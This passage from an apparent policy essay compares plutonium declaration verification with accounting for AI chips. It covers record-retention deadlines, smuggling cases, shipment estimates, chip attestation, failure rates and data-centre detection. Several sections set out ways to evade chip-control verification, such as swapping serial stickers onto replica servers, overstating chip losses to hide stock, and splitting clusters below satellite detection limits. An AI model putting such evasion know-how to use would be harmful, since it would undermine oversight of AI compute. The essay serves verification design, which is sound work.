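The random string, if it is long, stops outsiders from guessing the declaration. A plutonium total in whole kilograms, up to 10,000 kg, has only 10,000 possible values, and without the string anyone could hash them all in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. When the state is ready, it releases the declaration and the string, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the state has changed even one digit, the result will not match the published hash.

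Sébastien Philippe, Alexander Glaser and Edward Felten proposed in 2019 that a state could commit to a complete declaration at the start of negotiations and then reveal it in stages, with North Korea as their example. One way to build such a scheme is a hash tree:

1. The state writes one entry for each plant and year, adds a separate random string to each, and hashes them.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until only one hash is left.
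3. It publishes that final hash.
4. When inspectors pick an entry, the state reveals it with its random string and the few other hashes needed to recalculate the final one.

Five reactors that each ran for 40 years would give 200 annual entries. Proving that one entry was in the original declaration would take at most eight extra hashes, and the other 199 would stay secret. If the state had falsified 20 of the 200 entries and inspectors opened ten at random, they would have about a two in three chance of picking at least one false entry.

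A commitment proves that the state has not changed its account since a certain date, but the account may have been false from the start. To recognise a false entry, inspectors need physical evidence to compare it with, such as a refuelling log or a graphite sample, so commitments are of little use unless someone preserves that evidence as well.

A state could cheat in other ways. It could publish five commitments to five different histories and later open the most convenient one, so other governments would have to accept only one commitment, made on a known date. It could also claim to have lost the random strings. The hash algorithm itself could be broken. The US government published SHA-1 in 1995, and by 2017 researchers had produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. A commitment about plutonium may have to last much longer than 22 years, so publishing it under two unrelated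 algorithms would be prudent.

#### Deferred verification

Under deferred verification, a state declares all its weapons-usable material but divides it into an open segment, which inspectors may check, and a closed segment, which they may not. The closed segment includes everything in warheads and anything else the state wants to keep for national security. Inspectors measure closed-segment material only when it leaves that segment, by which time it no longer has to be shaped like a weapon part.

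If the invented state with 500 kg of plutonium puts 200 kg in the open segment and 300 kg in the closed one, inspectors measure the 200 kg straight away. If the state later dismantles some warheads and releases 100 kg from the closed segment, inspectors measure that too, and 200 kg should remain there. They can confirm the whole 500 kg only when the closed segment is empty, which could take decades.

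The closed segments could in principle be fairly small. Göttsche cites an assessment by Pavel Podvig and Ryan Snyder that only about 15% of the world's HEU and 7% of its separated plutonium were in weapons in 2019. In practice states would probably want to close off more, since a further 749 tonnes of HEU and 85 tonnes of plutonium were in military stocks outside weapons but available for them.

Deferral does not help with material outside both segments. Inspectors could find a hidden stock only through the production history, and the evidence for that history would be disappearing during the delay. The declared stock can safely stay closed for thirty years, but the refuelling logs and tails samples need attention at the start.

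### Arguments for waiting

An early declaration might entrench a false figure. Once a state has declared 450 kg and other governments have signed a treaty on that basis, nobody will be keen to reopen the matter, and the figure may come to be accepted without ever having been verified. Honest mistakes could also become permanent. If other governments had held the United States to its 1996 figure for plutonium in waste, it could not have corrected that figure, which turned out to be far too low.

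Even a false early declaration can be useful, and North Korea's 1992 declaration is the best example. Inspectors could show that it was false because it gave them a specific claim to compare with the waste samples. This benefit depends on inspectors testing the declaration promptly. An early figure left untested for thirty years may be worse than no figure, since people will have got used to accepting it.

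Honest states also need a way to correct their declarations, because officials who discover an error will be tempted to keep quiet if every revision counts as evidence of cheating. But unrestricted revisions would let a cheating state change its account whenever new evidence turns up. A sensible rule would allow corrections, keep the old version on file, and require the state to provide the records behind the change.

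The objection about secrecy is harder to answer. Iran told the IAEA in November 2026 that information on its nuclear programme must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited", as the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports. It was worried about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information and cited repeated American threats to bomb its nuclear facilities. Iran has obvious reasons to keep inspectors out regardless of that risk. Still, the United States and Israel had bombed plants that Iran had declared, and another government might conclude that a declaration could serve as a list of targets. That would be a little unfair to the IAEA, because the locations of Natanz and Fordow had been public for years and both attackers have their own large intelligence services.

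A state can limit what it reveals by publishing totals without locations, committing to the details cryptographically and keeping its warheads in a closed segment. Göttsche suggests that a first inspection might cover only one or two years of records from a single plant, which would not let anyone work out the total. These measures work fairly well for a large nuclear power, whose total is already roughly known, but less well for a small one. If a state has ten warheads, the total is a secret too, and inspectors eventually have to visit a physical site.

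Waiting might also bring better evidence. Modern instruments helped correct the old American waste figures, and laboratories can now date single particles of uranium. Governments also open secret archives. In 1995 the United States declassified more than 860,000 images that its early spy satellites took between 1960 and 1972. Such images can show when a state built a reactor, and sometimes whether its cooling towers were steaming on a particular day. They cannot show the reactor's power on the days between, so they are better for catching a false operating history than for calculating how much plutonium the reactor made.

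A state need not wait for newly declassified images or better instruments before making its declaration. Images declassified afterward are a better test of the declaration, because the state had to choose its figures without knowing what the images would show. Better instruments help only if there is still something to measure. In the 500 kg example, suppose new methods halve the error. If the evidence has survived, the error falls from 10% to 5%, leaving 25 kg uncertain, or about six weapons. If lost evidence has widened the error to 30%, halving it still leaves 15%, or 75 kg, enough for about 19 weapons. That is worse than the original 10%.

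The harm from delay depends on the type of evidence. Sampling a graphite core in sealed storage can wait unless the owner plans to dismantle it, and later instruments will probably be better. A state with a limited budget would do better to spend it on sampling tails it is about to re-enrich and interviewing operators who are about to retire.

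## Manufacturing, sales and customs records of AI chips already shipped

AI chips, the data-centre processors used to train and run AI models, may one day need a baseline declaration too, though no treaty limits them yet. Most of the world's stock is only a few years old, so most of the paperwork should still exist. It is also possible to work out in advance when that paperwork will start to disappear, which nobody did for plutonium.

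Governments already have one reason to want a count of AI chips. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and it cannot tell how well the restrictions work without knowing how many chips still get through. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the AI training capacity that China acquired in 2024. That range is too wide to show whether the controls are working well or failing badly.

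A treaty on AI would need a count of chips for a different reason. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors check how a state had trained its AI models by examining records stored on the chips. This works only if no state has a large store of chips that inspectors do not know about. A state could leave a data centre off its declaration, just as it could hide HEU in a tunnel, so inspectors would again face the problem of completeness.

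The count also needs a unit, because some chips are much more powerful than others. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research group Epoch AI, gives its estimates in "H100-equivalents". It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the figure for Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia's older A100 as about 0.3.

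### The paper trail of one chip

Suppose an H100 left a factory in Taiwan in 2023 and now sits in a data centre in Malaysia. The manufacturer, TSMC, printed about 60 copies of the chip's circuits, called dies, on a silicon wafer, then packaged a working die with stacks of high-bandwidth memory from another company. A server maker such as Dell or Supermicro put the finished chip in a server with seven others, and a distributor sold the server to a company that rents it out by the hour.

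| Step | Who holds the record | What it identifies | Where the trail usually breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wafer fabrication | TSMC | Wafers and batches | Outsiders do not know how many dies worked |
| Memory and packaging | Memory makers, TSMC | Batches, then finished chips | Outsiders see only rough totals |
| Server assembly | Server maker | Chips and servers, by serial number | A later owner may take the server apart |
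| Distribution | Seller and distributor | Orders, often with serial numbers | The named buyer may be a front |
| Customs | Exporter, carrier, customs agencies | Quantity, value and product code | Codes are broad and descriptions can be false |
| Purchase | Buyer | Often single servers | Few outsiders ever check |
| Resale | Broker and new owner | Whatever they write down | The original seller hears nothing |
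| Cloud rental | Cloud company | Customers and hours used | The customer may be acting for someone else |

The server maker's record is probably the most useful, because it can tie the serial numbers of particular chips to a server and a customer. Customs records are much weaker because, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*, their product codes cover all processors and computers and cannot separate AI chips from ordinary PC parts.

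Exporters did not need an American licence to send the chip to Malaysia, so US officials never received an application naming its final user. On 19 November 2026, the United States began requiring licences for exports to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that buyers with American headquarters are exempt, but their suppliers must report the shipments. The rule also requires licences for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies, so some cloud rentals will now leave a government record. Exporters who shipped chips to these countries before the rule have no licence records for those shipments.

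Most of the world's AI chips should be easier to trace than this one. At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of all AI computing power, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. All five are public companies whose auditors check their assets. A government could count most of this computing power by asking them, but would then have to find the other 29%.

### When companies may destroy the records

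American exporters must keep their records for five years. The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 762.6 Period of retention* starts the five years at the latest of the export, any known resale or diversion abroad, or any other end to the transaction. A separate rule on export filings, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Retention of export information and the authority to require production of documents*, also sets five years, unless another agency requires longer.

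Other jurisdictions have similar periods for trade documents. Accounting laws can require companies to keep invoices and ledgers for much longer.

| Records | Minimum period | Shipped in 2022 | Shipped in 2023 | Shipped in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export and import records | 5 years from export or entry | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
| Singapore trade permits | 5 years from approval | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
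| EU dual-use export records | 5 years from the end of the year | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Taiwan accounting vouchers | 5 years from the annual closing | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
| Taiwan ledgers | 10 years from the annual closing | 2033 | 2034 | 2035 |
| China accounting vouchers and ledgers | 30 years from the end of the year | 2053 | 2054 | 2055 |

The last three columns give the first year in which a company may start destroying the records. That year has passed for the oldest AI chips still in use. Exporters must keep these records for five years, the same period as on the label above JEEP II's chart paper. Nvidia first shipped the A100 in June 2020, so exporters have been free to discard the earliest A100 records since June 2025.

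Under the American rule, exporters can destroy records of undetected chip smuggling sooner than records of smuggling they know about. Suppose a company exports a server in June 2023 and the buyer secretly resells it to China in March 2025. The exporter must keep its records until March 2030 if it learns of the resale, but can destroy them in June 2028 if it doesn't.

While the industry is growing quickly, losing the records of chips more than five years old hardly affects an estimate of the total computing power shipped. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If growth were steady at that rate, chips more than five years old would account for about 1% of all the computing power ever shipped (1 ÷ 2.5⁵).

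This would change if production stopped, as it might under a strict treaty. Suppose production grew 2.5-fold a year for years and then stopped at the end of 2026. By the end of 2029, the American rule would have allowed exporters to destroy the records for 16% of all the computing power ever shipped. That share would rise to 40% by the end of 2030 and 100% by the end of 2031. If a treaty body took five years to agree on inspection procedures, exporters' legal duty to keep the last of these records could have just ended.

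These are legal minimums, and many companies will keep files longer because digital storage is cheap. Others delete them on schedule, partly because old records can be used against them in court. A government can stop the deletion fairly easily. According to the export-software company Shipping Solutions, if an agency requests a shipment's records before the five years are up, the exporter must keep them until it has written permission to destroy them. Requests sent now could save the records from 2022.

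China's 30-year rule may be the most useful for smuggled chips. Selling them is legal inside China, so a Chinese buyer has no obvious reason under Chinese law to falsify its invoices. But foreign inspectors would need China's permission to read those invoices.

### Buyers that exist mainly on paper

A rule requiring a company to keep records works only if someone remains to follow it. Alan Hao Hsu founded the Texas company Hao Global in 2014, but it was inactive until October 2024. Covering Katy's *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling AI chips to China* describes how Hsu then used the company to buy Nvidia chips, operating from a vacant office suite with a fake address. By May 2025 it had bought or tried to buy $160.8 million worth from a supplier in North Carolina. A US attorney called it a shell company with "virtually no assets or resources", KEDT (2025) reports.

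If the owner dissolves such a company, investigators may have no one to ask for its files and no company to fine. The supplier still has its own copy of every order, but even an authentic invoice lists the wrong destination if the customer was fake.

The number of chips exported can stay unclear even after a guilty plea. Hsu and others exported or tried to export more than 7,000 chips, according to court documents cited in CyberScoop's *As White House moves to send AI chips to China*. Epoch AI, citing the plea deal, counts only 1,776 as having reached China.

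Some smuggling leaves very little paper. In a related case, workers at a New Jersey warehouse replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented company, "SANDKYAN". One worker told investigators that instructions came through an encrypted group chat and pay came in cash. The shipping papers described the goods as generic computer parts, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*. Someone reading those papers in 2035 would have no reason to think they concerned AI chips.

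Staff turnover can do similar damage without any crime. A sales manager may know that a customer's building could not hold the servers it ordered, but the order form has nowhere to record this. After the manager changes jobs, the order looks like any other, much as the Dounreay figures looked normal to people who had not kept the accounts.

### Reconstructing the Supermicro shipments

The largest American case so far shows what investigators need when official records are false. In March 2026, prosecutors charged Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro; Steven Chang, who ran its Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, a broker. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the alleged scheme.

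A company in Southeast Asia ordered about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 and signed papers saying it would use them itself. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

Supermicro's compliance team became suspicious of the growing orders, paused shipments and began audits. In August 2025 it counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Prosecutors say the real servers had already gone and the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas for such inspections. Before a visit by US officials that December, Sun and another broker allegedly loosened serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto replicas.

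Prosecutors pieced together the real route from encrypted messages and warehouse camera footage, which no export rule is designed to preserve. In the messages, the defendants discussed how many servers to order and where in China to deliver them. The footage showed the work on the stickers. Security cameras commonly overwrite their footage within weeks or months, and people can set messages to delete themselves. Companies must keep end-user papers for five years, but in this case the papers were forged.

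Sun has since pleaded guilty to four counts, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang is still at large, so much of the account remains an allegation. It is also incomplete, because the indictment specifies only about $510 million worth of servers that went to China, all within a few weeks in April and May 2025. For the whole scheme, Epoch AI assumes a range of $1.25 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still a twofold uncertainty even though investigators had messages, video and the power to arrest people.

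### How many chips companies have shipped

Most chip companies do not publish how many they sell, so outsiders estimate it from revenue. Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts with what Nvidia earns from AI hardware each quarter, divides this among its products using the company's comments to investors, and then divides by price:

chips shipped = revenue from that model ÷ average price

Estimating the number of chips sold from revenue depends heavily on the assumed price, which varied by customer and year. Epoch AI estimates that revenue from Nvidia's Hopper generation (the H100 and H200) had reached about $126 billion by October 2025. That is 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each or 5 million at $25,000, a difference of about 800,000.

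Nvidia's shipment figures provide one good test of Epoch AI's model. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Its combined total is only about 2% too low because the overestimate for Hopper partly offset an underestimate of about 15% for Blackwell. In most of Epoch AI's ranges for other chips and periods, the highest figure is twice the lowest.

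Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in April 2026 the group removed about 1 million H100-equivalents that it had counted by mistake because of outdated figures for one company, Oracle. This was around 5% of the world total, which implies a total of roughly 20 million at the end of 2025. The error was bigger than Epoch AI's central estimate of all the computing power ever smuggled into China.

### How many chips smugglers have taken to China

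That estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) derives it in two ways.

One estimate starts with chips leaving legitimate channels. Indictments and news reports describe about 282,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Epoch AI lowers this figure to allow for false allegations and chips that never arrived, then raises it to allow for undiscovered cases. The increase is largely a guess. Without the reduction, the total would be about 350,000 if investigators had found 80% of the smuggling, but 2.8 million if they had found 10%. Epoch AI's central assumption is that they found 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion. Its final estimate by this method is 530,000.

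The other method starts with sellers in the Chinese grey market. Journalists have found dozens of them, and each might handle about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI multiplies the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle and gets 700,000 chips.

The two figures are reassuringly close, but their ranges are so wide that some overlap was to be expected. Both also rely on some of the same journalism. Earlier estimates are not fully independent either. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built its estimate on CNAS's, and Epoch AI used part of CNAS's method.

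| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 (191,000–1.0 million) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 (211,000–1.1 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Customs data offer a more independent check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade figures from two countries often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods that only pass through a port, so the gap may point to smuggling but doesn't establish how much occurred. Both countries will probably keep these published totals long after companies have discarded the underlying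 invoices.

C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit trade, used public data to trace individual shipments and identified 50 that were diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. Together they were worth about $13.4 million, less than half a percent of the Malaysian gap.

### Checking sales against production

In principle, inspectors could test a company's sales figures by working out how many chips its suppliers made:

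expected sales = wafers × dies per wafer × yield − scrap − increase in stock

Yield is the share of dies that work. If TSMC processed 100,000 wafers with 60 dies on each, a yield of 70% would give 4.2 million chips and a yield of 80% would give 4.8 million. The difference of 600,000 is more than Epoch AI's central estimate of how many chips were smuggled into China in two years. TSMC knows its yields and could show them to inspectors, but manufacturers guard these figures closely. Yield is also slightly hard to define, because a company can switch off the faulty part of a die and sell the die as a weaker model.

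The supply of memory sets a second limit on how many chips could have been made. Each H100 has five working stacks of memory, so 4.8 million chips would need 24 million stacks. If the memory makers had delivered only 21 million, there could be no more than 4.2 million H100s. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, the group tracks wafers, packaging and memory for the leading chip designers, but only from the start of 2024, and it measures memory in dollars instead of stacks. A state or company trying to hide production would have to falsify the records of several suppliers in different countries, which is much harder than altering one ledger.

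The remaining terms cause trouble too:

- Chips in a warehouse look like missing chips. In January 2026 the United States began to consider licences for selling H200s to China case by case. The new rule could permit exports of up to one million chips, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. If Nvidia made 100,000 of them before the licences arrived, they would count as produced but not as sold.
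- Returns can push the count either way. If Nvidia replaces a faulty chip, it has made two chips for one sale. If it repairs the old one and sells it again, one chip appears in the sales records twice.
- Scrap is the easiest term to abuse. A company that claims to have destroyed 3% of 5 million finished chips is asking inspectors to accept the loss of 150,000, much as a state might claim that its missing plutonium went into the waste.

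Even perfect production figures would not reveal most known smuggling. Supermicro sold its servers openly and booked the revenue, so the chips in them appear correctly in both production and sales records. To find smuggled chips, inspectors would need to compare the number each buyer received with the number it can account for. Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's checks of its sites found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 or so may be in China, in storage or in data centres that Nvidia did not visit. Epoch AI's model includes the possibility that none were smuggled.

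### When a state makes its own chips

All these checks depend on companies in several countries holding records of the same transaction. A state that makes its own chips can control the foundry, the server maker and the buyer. No chip has to cross a border, so there are no customs records to check.

Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power within China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, although Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make less than 4% as much of it as Nvidia in 2026. Epoch AI takes its Huawei volumes from outside analysts, so the largest part of China's recent supply is also among the hardest to check. Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, does publish how many units it makes and sells.

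Foreign suppliers still hold part of the record, because Chinese companies have used imported components. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that TSMC made more than three million advanced dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules, and that Huawei stockpiled dies and memory before controls took effect. Huawei's Ascend 910C uses two dies, so three million would be enough for 1.5 million processors if Huawei had all of them and enough memory. Memory seems to have been scarce. Many of the dies may still be in storage, and a declaration that listed only finished chips would omit them.

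## How long AI chips and data centres remain countable

If the invoices are gone or forged, inspectors can still count the chips. Each chip is a separate object with its own number, so counting chips is easier than accounting for plutonium. But a chip holds almost no trace of where it has been, and its owner may have resold or shredded it before inspectors arrive.

### What an inspector can read from a chip

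Nvidia prints a serial number on each of its GPUs, the graphics processors it sells as AI chips (Nvidia, 2023). The label is weak evidence, given what the brokers with the hair dryer allegedly did. Software can also read the number from the hardware, along with a second identifier called a UUID. An inspector should count UUIDs, because several GPUs on one board may share a serial number, according to Nvidia's manual for its monitoring tool.

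Newer chips also have a cryptographic identity, which is much harder to fake. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis, describes how it works:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia fuses a secret key into the GPU and issues a certificate for it.
2. When someone asks the GPU to identify itself, it signs a report on its firmware and settings, using a second key certified by the first.
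3. The person asking checks the signature against a chain of five certificates, which ends with Nvidia's own root certificate.

This process is called attestation. A non-working replica could not produce a valid signature, so the dummy servers in the Supermicro case would have failed the test if inspectors had run it. But a genuine chip would pass in either Malaysia or China, so attestation does not show where the machine is, as *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out.

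Chips also keep some record of wear. Owners of Nvidia's A100 and later GPUs cannot use the monitoring tool to clear the lifetime count of memory errors. The GPU can replace degraded memory with spare rows, and according to Nvidia's *Row Remapping*, this repair lasts for the life of the GPU. On some chips of the H100's generation, Nvidia repairs memory by permanently altering fuses, which changes the measurements used in attestation. Nvidia warns that older driver software rejects the repaired chips, so an inspector using it could mistake a repair for tampering.

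| Evidence | What it shows about manufacture | Past location | Past use | What the maker's records add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and UUID | Which chip it is | None | None | Date made and first buyer |
| Built-in key | That the chip is genuine | None | None | The certificates needed for the check |
| Event log | Nothing | None | Events since the driver last loaded | Little |
| Error counts and memory repairs | Nothing | None | Some wear, mostly undated | Perhaps the date of a factory repair |

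An inspector cannot calculate a chip's history from any of this. Americium builds up in plutonium at a known rate whatever the owner does, but a chip has no equivalent. Its wear depends on heat, workload and luck, and an H100 that spent four years in a warehouse may look almost new. A clean memory record is also poor evidence of light use. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025) analysed two and a half years of errors on an American supercomputer and found that GPU memory went more than 30 times as long between errors as the rest of the GPU hardware.

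The maker's database matters more than anything on the chip. If Nvidia gave inspectors a full list of the chips it had made, they could compare it with the chips they had found and identify every missing one, which nobody could do with plutonium. Without the list, inspectors who found 10,000 genuine serial numbers would know that 10,000 chips exist, but not whether another 2,000 are in a different building. For Huawei's chips, the list would come from a company inside the state under inspection.

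### Physical life and accounting life

Companies spread the cost of a chip over several years in their accounts, a practice called depreciation. Investors and analysts disagree about how many years they should use. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Michael Burry accused large technology companies of stretching the period and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The research firm Alpine Macro thought the fears were overstated.

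An inspector can mostly ignore this argument, because a chip may keep working after its book value reaches zero or break years before then.

When a chip stops being worth its electricity matters more than when it fails. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) explains that a data centre with a fixed power supply can earn several times as much by using that power for newer chips. The old chips then usually go to a buyer with cheaper electricity or less demanding work, and sometimes to a scrapyard.

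Estimates of how long chips physically last vary widely. Epoch AI found figures from three years to more than nine, based partly on two large machines:

- Titan, an American supercomputer with 18,688 GPUs, averaged 2.9 years between failures per GPU over six years. But *GPU Lifetimes on Titan Supercomputer* describes three rounds of repair work on the GPUs and their mountings, and finds that reliability depended on how well the GPUs shed heat.
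- Meta trained its Llama 3 405B model on 16,384 H100s. In 54 days, GPU faults interrupted the work 148 times and memory faults 72 times. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports that this amounts to about 9% of the chips a year. Epoch AI counts 268 GPU-related failures in the same run, which would be about 11%.

Many of these failures were probably temporary. A fault that stops a training run may need only a restart, so Epoch AI treats both figures as lower bounds on how long chips last.

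Other evidence suggests that chips can last longer. Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, notes that Google claims to have eight-year-old AI chips running at full use, and that the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Technicians can replace the chips inside a server while it stays in service, so Amazon's statement is somewhat weaker evidence of how long the chips themselves last. Goedecke also quotes an anonymous commenter whose university cluster had lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years.

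Resale prices fall much faster than chips fail. Epoch AI assumes a drop of 30% a year, or about two-thirds after three years. The financial analyst Gil Luria puts the loss at 85–90% within three to four years, according to SpaceDaily. On Luria's figures, an H100 that cost $30,000 would then sell for $3,000 to $4,500, and a thousand of them would cost no more than $4.5 million. Many more organisations could afford the chips at that price than new, and most would be smaller and less well known than the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power.

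Nobody seems to publish figures on how many AI chips owners strip for parts or shred. This gap may be a bigger problem for a count than the uncertainty about failures, because shredding leaves no readable serial number.

### One million chips after ten years

The following example is illustrative. Suppose a state receives one million chips this year and no more after that. The low loss rate comes from the university cluster: if exactly 20% failed in six years, the rate is about 3.7% a year. The high rate is the 9% from Meta's training run. With a constant rate:

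chips left = 1,000,000 × (1 − annual loss rate)^years

The last column instead uses an assumption from Epoch AI's model of Nvidia's installed chips, that lifetimes cluster around five years with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Years after delivery | Low loss (3.7% a year) | High loss (9% a year) | Chips wear out at about five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 894,000 | 754,000 | 909,000 |
| 5 | 830,000 | 624,000 | 500,000 |
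| 10 | 689,000 | 389,000 | about 400 |

The assumed failure rate makes fairly little difference after three years, but after ten, inspectors should expect to find most of the chips at the low rate and almost none at the high rate. The published evidence is not enough to show which rate is right, because data centres have not run modern AI chips for ten years. The low rate is based on one anonymous comment. The high rate probably overstates permanent failures, but it leaves out working chips that owners throw away.

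A state could exploit this uncertainty. Suppose it loses 3.7% of its chips a year but tells inspectors it loses 9%, a figure it could support with published data. By describing working chips as scrap, it could hide about 206,000 of them after five years and 300,000 after ten.

A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), proposes a good way to account for chips in future. It would count every broken or surplus chip as a working one until an international body had certified its destruction, and would forbid parties to destroy chips unsupervised. Owners would have to store their dead chips, which would be inconvenient but not difficult. Those who wanted to keep working chips switched off could easily prove that they were off. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests stacking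 them on a table, away from the racks, cooling and network connections they need to run.

The rule cannot help with chips shredded before the treaty. For those, inspectors would have a recycler's receipt at best.

### What data centres leave behind

Most AI chips run in large buildings that are hard to hide. As of September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* used satellite images and building permits to cover 86 sites with an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A satellite image from 2025 should still show that year's cooling equipment in twenty years, provided somebody keeps the file, and a state cannot withdraw the image.

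Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, put the method's practical lower limit at about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs a bank of cooling towers or large chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use air-cooled chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units outside. An automated classifier that they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four below that size.

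Electricity records have similar limits. AI data centres draw power steadily day and night, unlike offices and shops, but so do cold stores and cryptocurrency mines. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. A data centre that draws 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100s, is one of millions of mid-sized commercial customers. The steady pattern is also visible only in hourly readings. If a utility has kept only monthly bills, an inspector in 2035 would see how much electricity a building used but not at what times of day.

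Even a perfect power record gives only a rough count of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten allow about a kilowatt for each H100, so 10 megawatts would power about 10,000 chips. But an H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI says a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips, which would put the count nearer 7,000. The owner may also have replaced the chips with newer ones that do far more work on the same power, which would not necessarily change the electricity bill or the appearance of the roof.

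Once the owner has removed the chips, a data centre is much like the French enrichment plant at Pierrelatte after dismantling. In both cases, inspectors can tell that the facility existed and estimate its capacity, but they cannot tell how much of that capacity the owner used or what for.

Ownership records cover more chips than satellites do. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (apparently counted in H100-equivalents) to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million are in China and most of the rest belong to smaller companies. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of this could be traced too, leaving around a million chips with no known owner. That would be enough for ten hidden clusters of 100,000, although hiding even one that large would be difficult. They conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites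 of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

### Whether old chips still matter

Plutonium hidden in 1970 could still be used in a bomb, but hidden chips eventually stop working. At a loss rate of 9% a year, half of a hidden stock has failed after a little over seven years; at 3.7%, this takes almost nineteen. The danger is greatest when the records are gone but many of the chips still work. American exporters are allowed to destroy their records after five years, when between 624,000 and 830,000 of the million chips in the example would still work at these constant loss rates.

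Chips also change owners far more often than fissile material does. An H100 can have several owners in five years, while one government may keep a plutonium ingot permanently.

The usual reply is that old chips soon stop mattering because there are so many new ones. So far, old chips have lost importance much faster than any stock of plutonium has. Epoch AI estimates that Volta chips provided 96% of the computing power of Nvidia's AI hardware at the start of 2020 and 2% at the end of 2024. The share of the next generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% to 21% in two years. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so everything installed before that year made up at most a third of the total by the end of it.

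Whether a few thousand old chips matter depends on what a treaty is trying to prevent. They are negligible next to a rival's millions of new ones if governments worry about that rival getting ahead. But if the aim is to stop anyone from training a model above some fixed size, the old chips could matter regardless of how many chips exist elsewhere.

The draft treaty takes the second approach. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and Meta's run achieved about 38% of the theoretical maximum. At that efficiency, 1,000 H100s would reach the limit in about a month:

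1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.38 × 2.6 million seconds ≈ 10²⁴

A thousand H100s are about 0.005% of the world's stock, and satellites would probably miss them. The same draft would require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, the number in two servers.

More efficient algorithms make old chips more useful. Suppose, for illustration, that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. After five years, each chip can do what 32 could at the start. If failures reduce 1,000 chips to 624 in that time, the remaining chips can do as much of this training as about 20,000 originally could, so the stock is about twenty times as capable of breaking the rule.

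A cluster of pooled old chips is easier to spot because it needs more power for the same work. An A100 has about 0.3 times the computing power of an H100 but uses more than half as much electricity, so a cluster of A100s needs nearly twice the power. A state could avoid being spotted this way by splitting the chips between small sites, which is becoming more practical as training methods that need less communication between chips improve. The reply also assumes that factories keep producing chips, which a strict treaty might stop.

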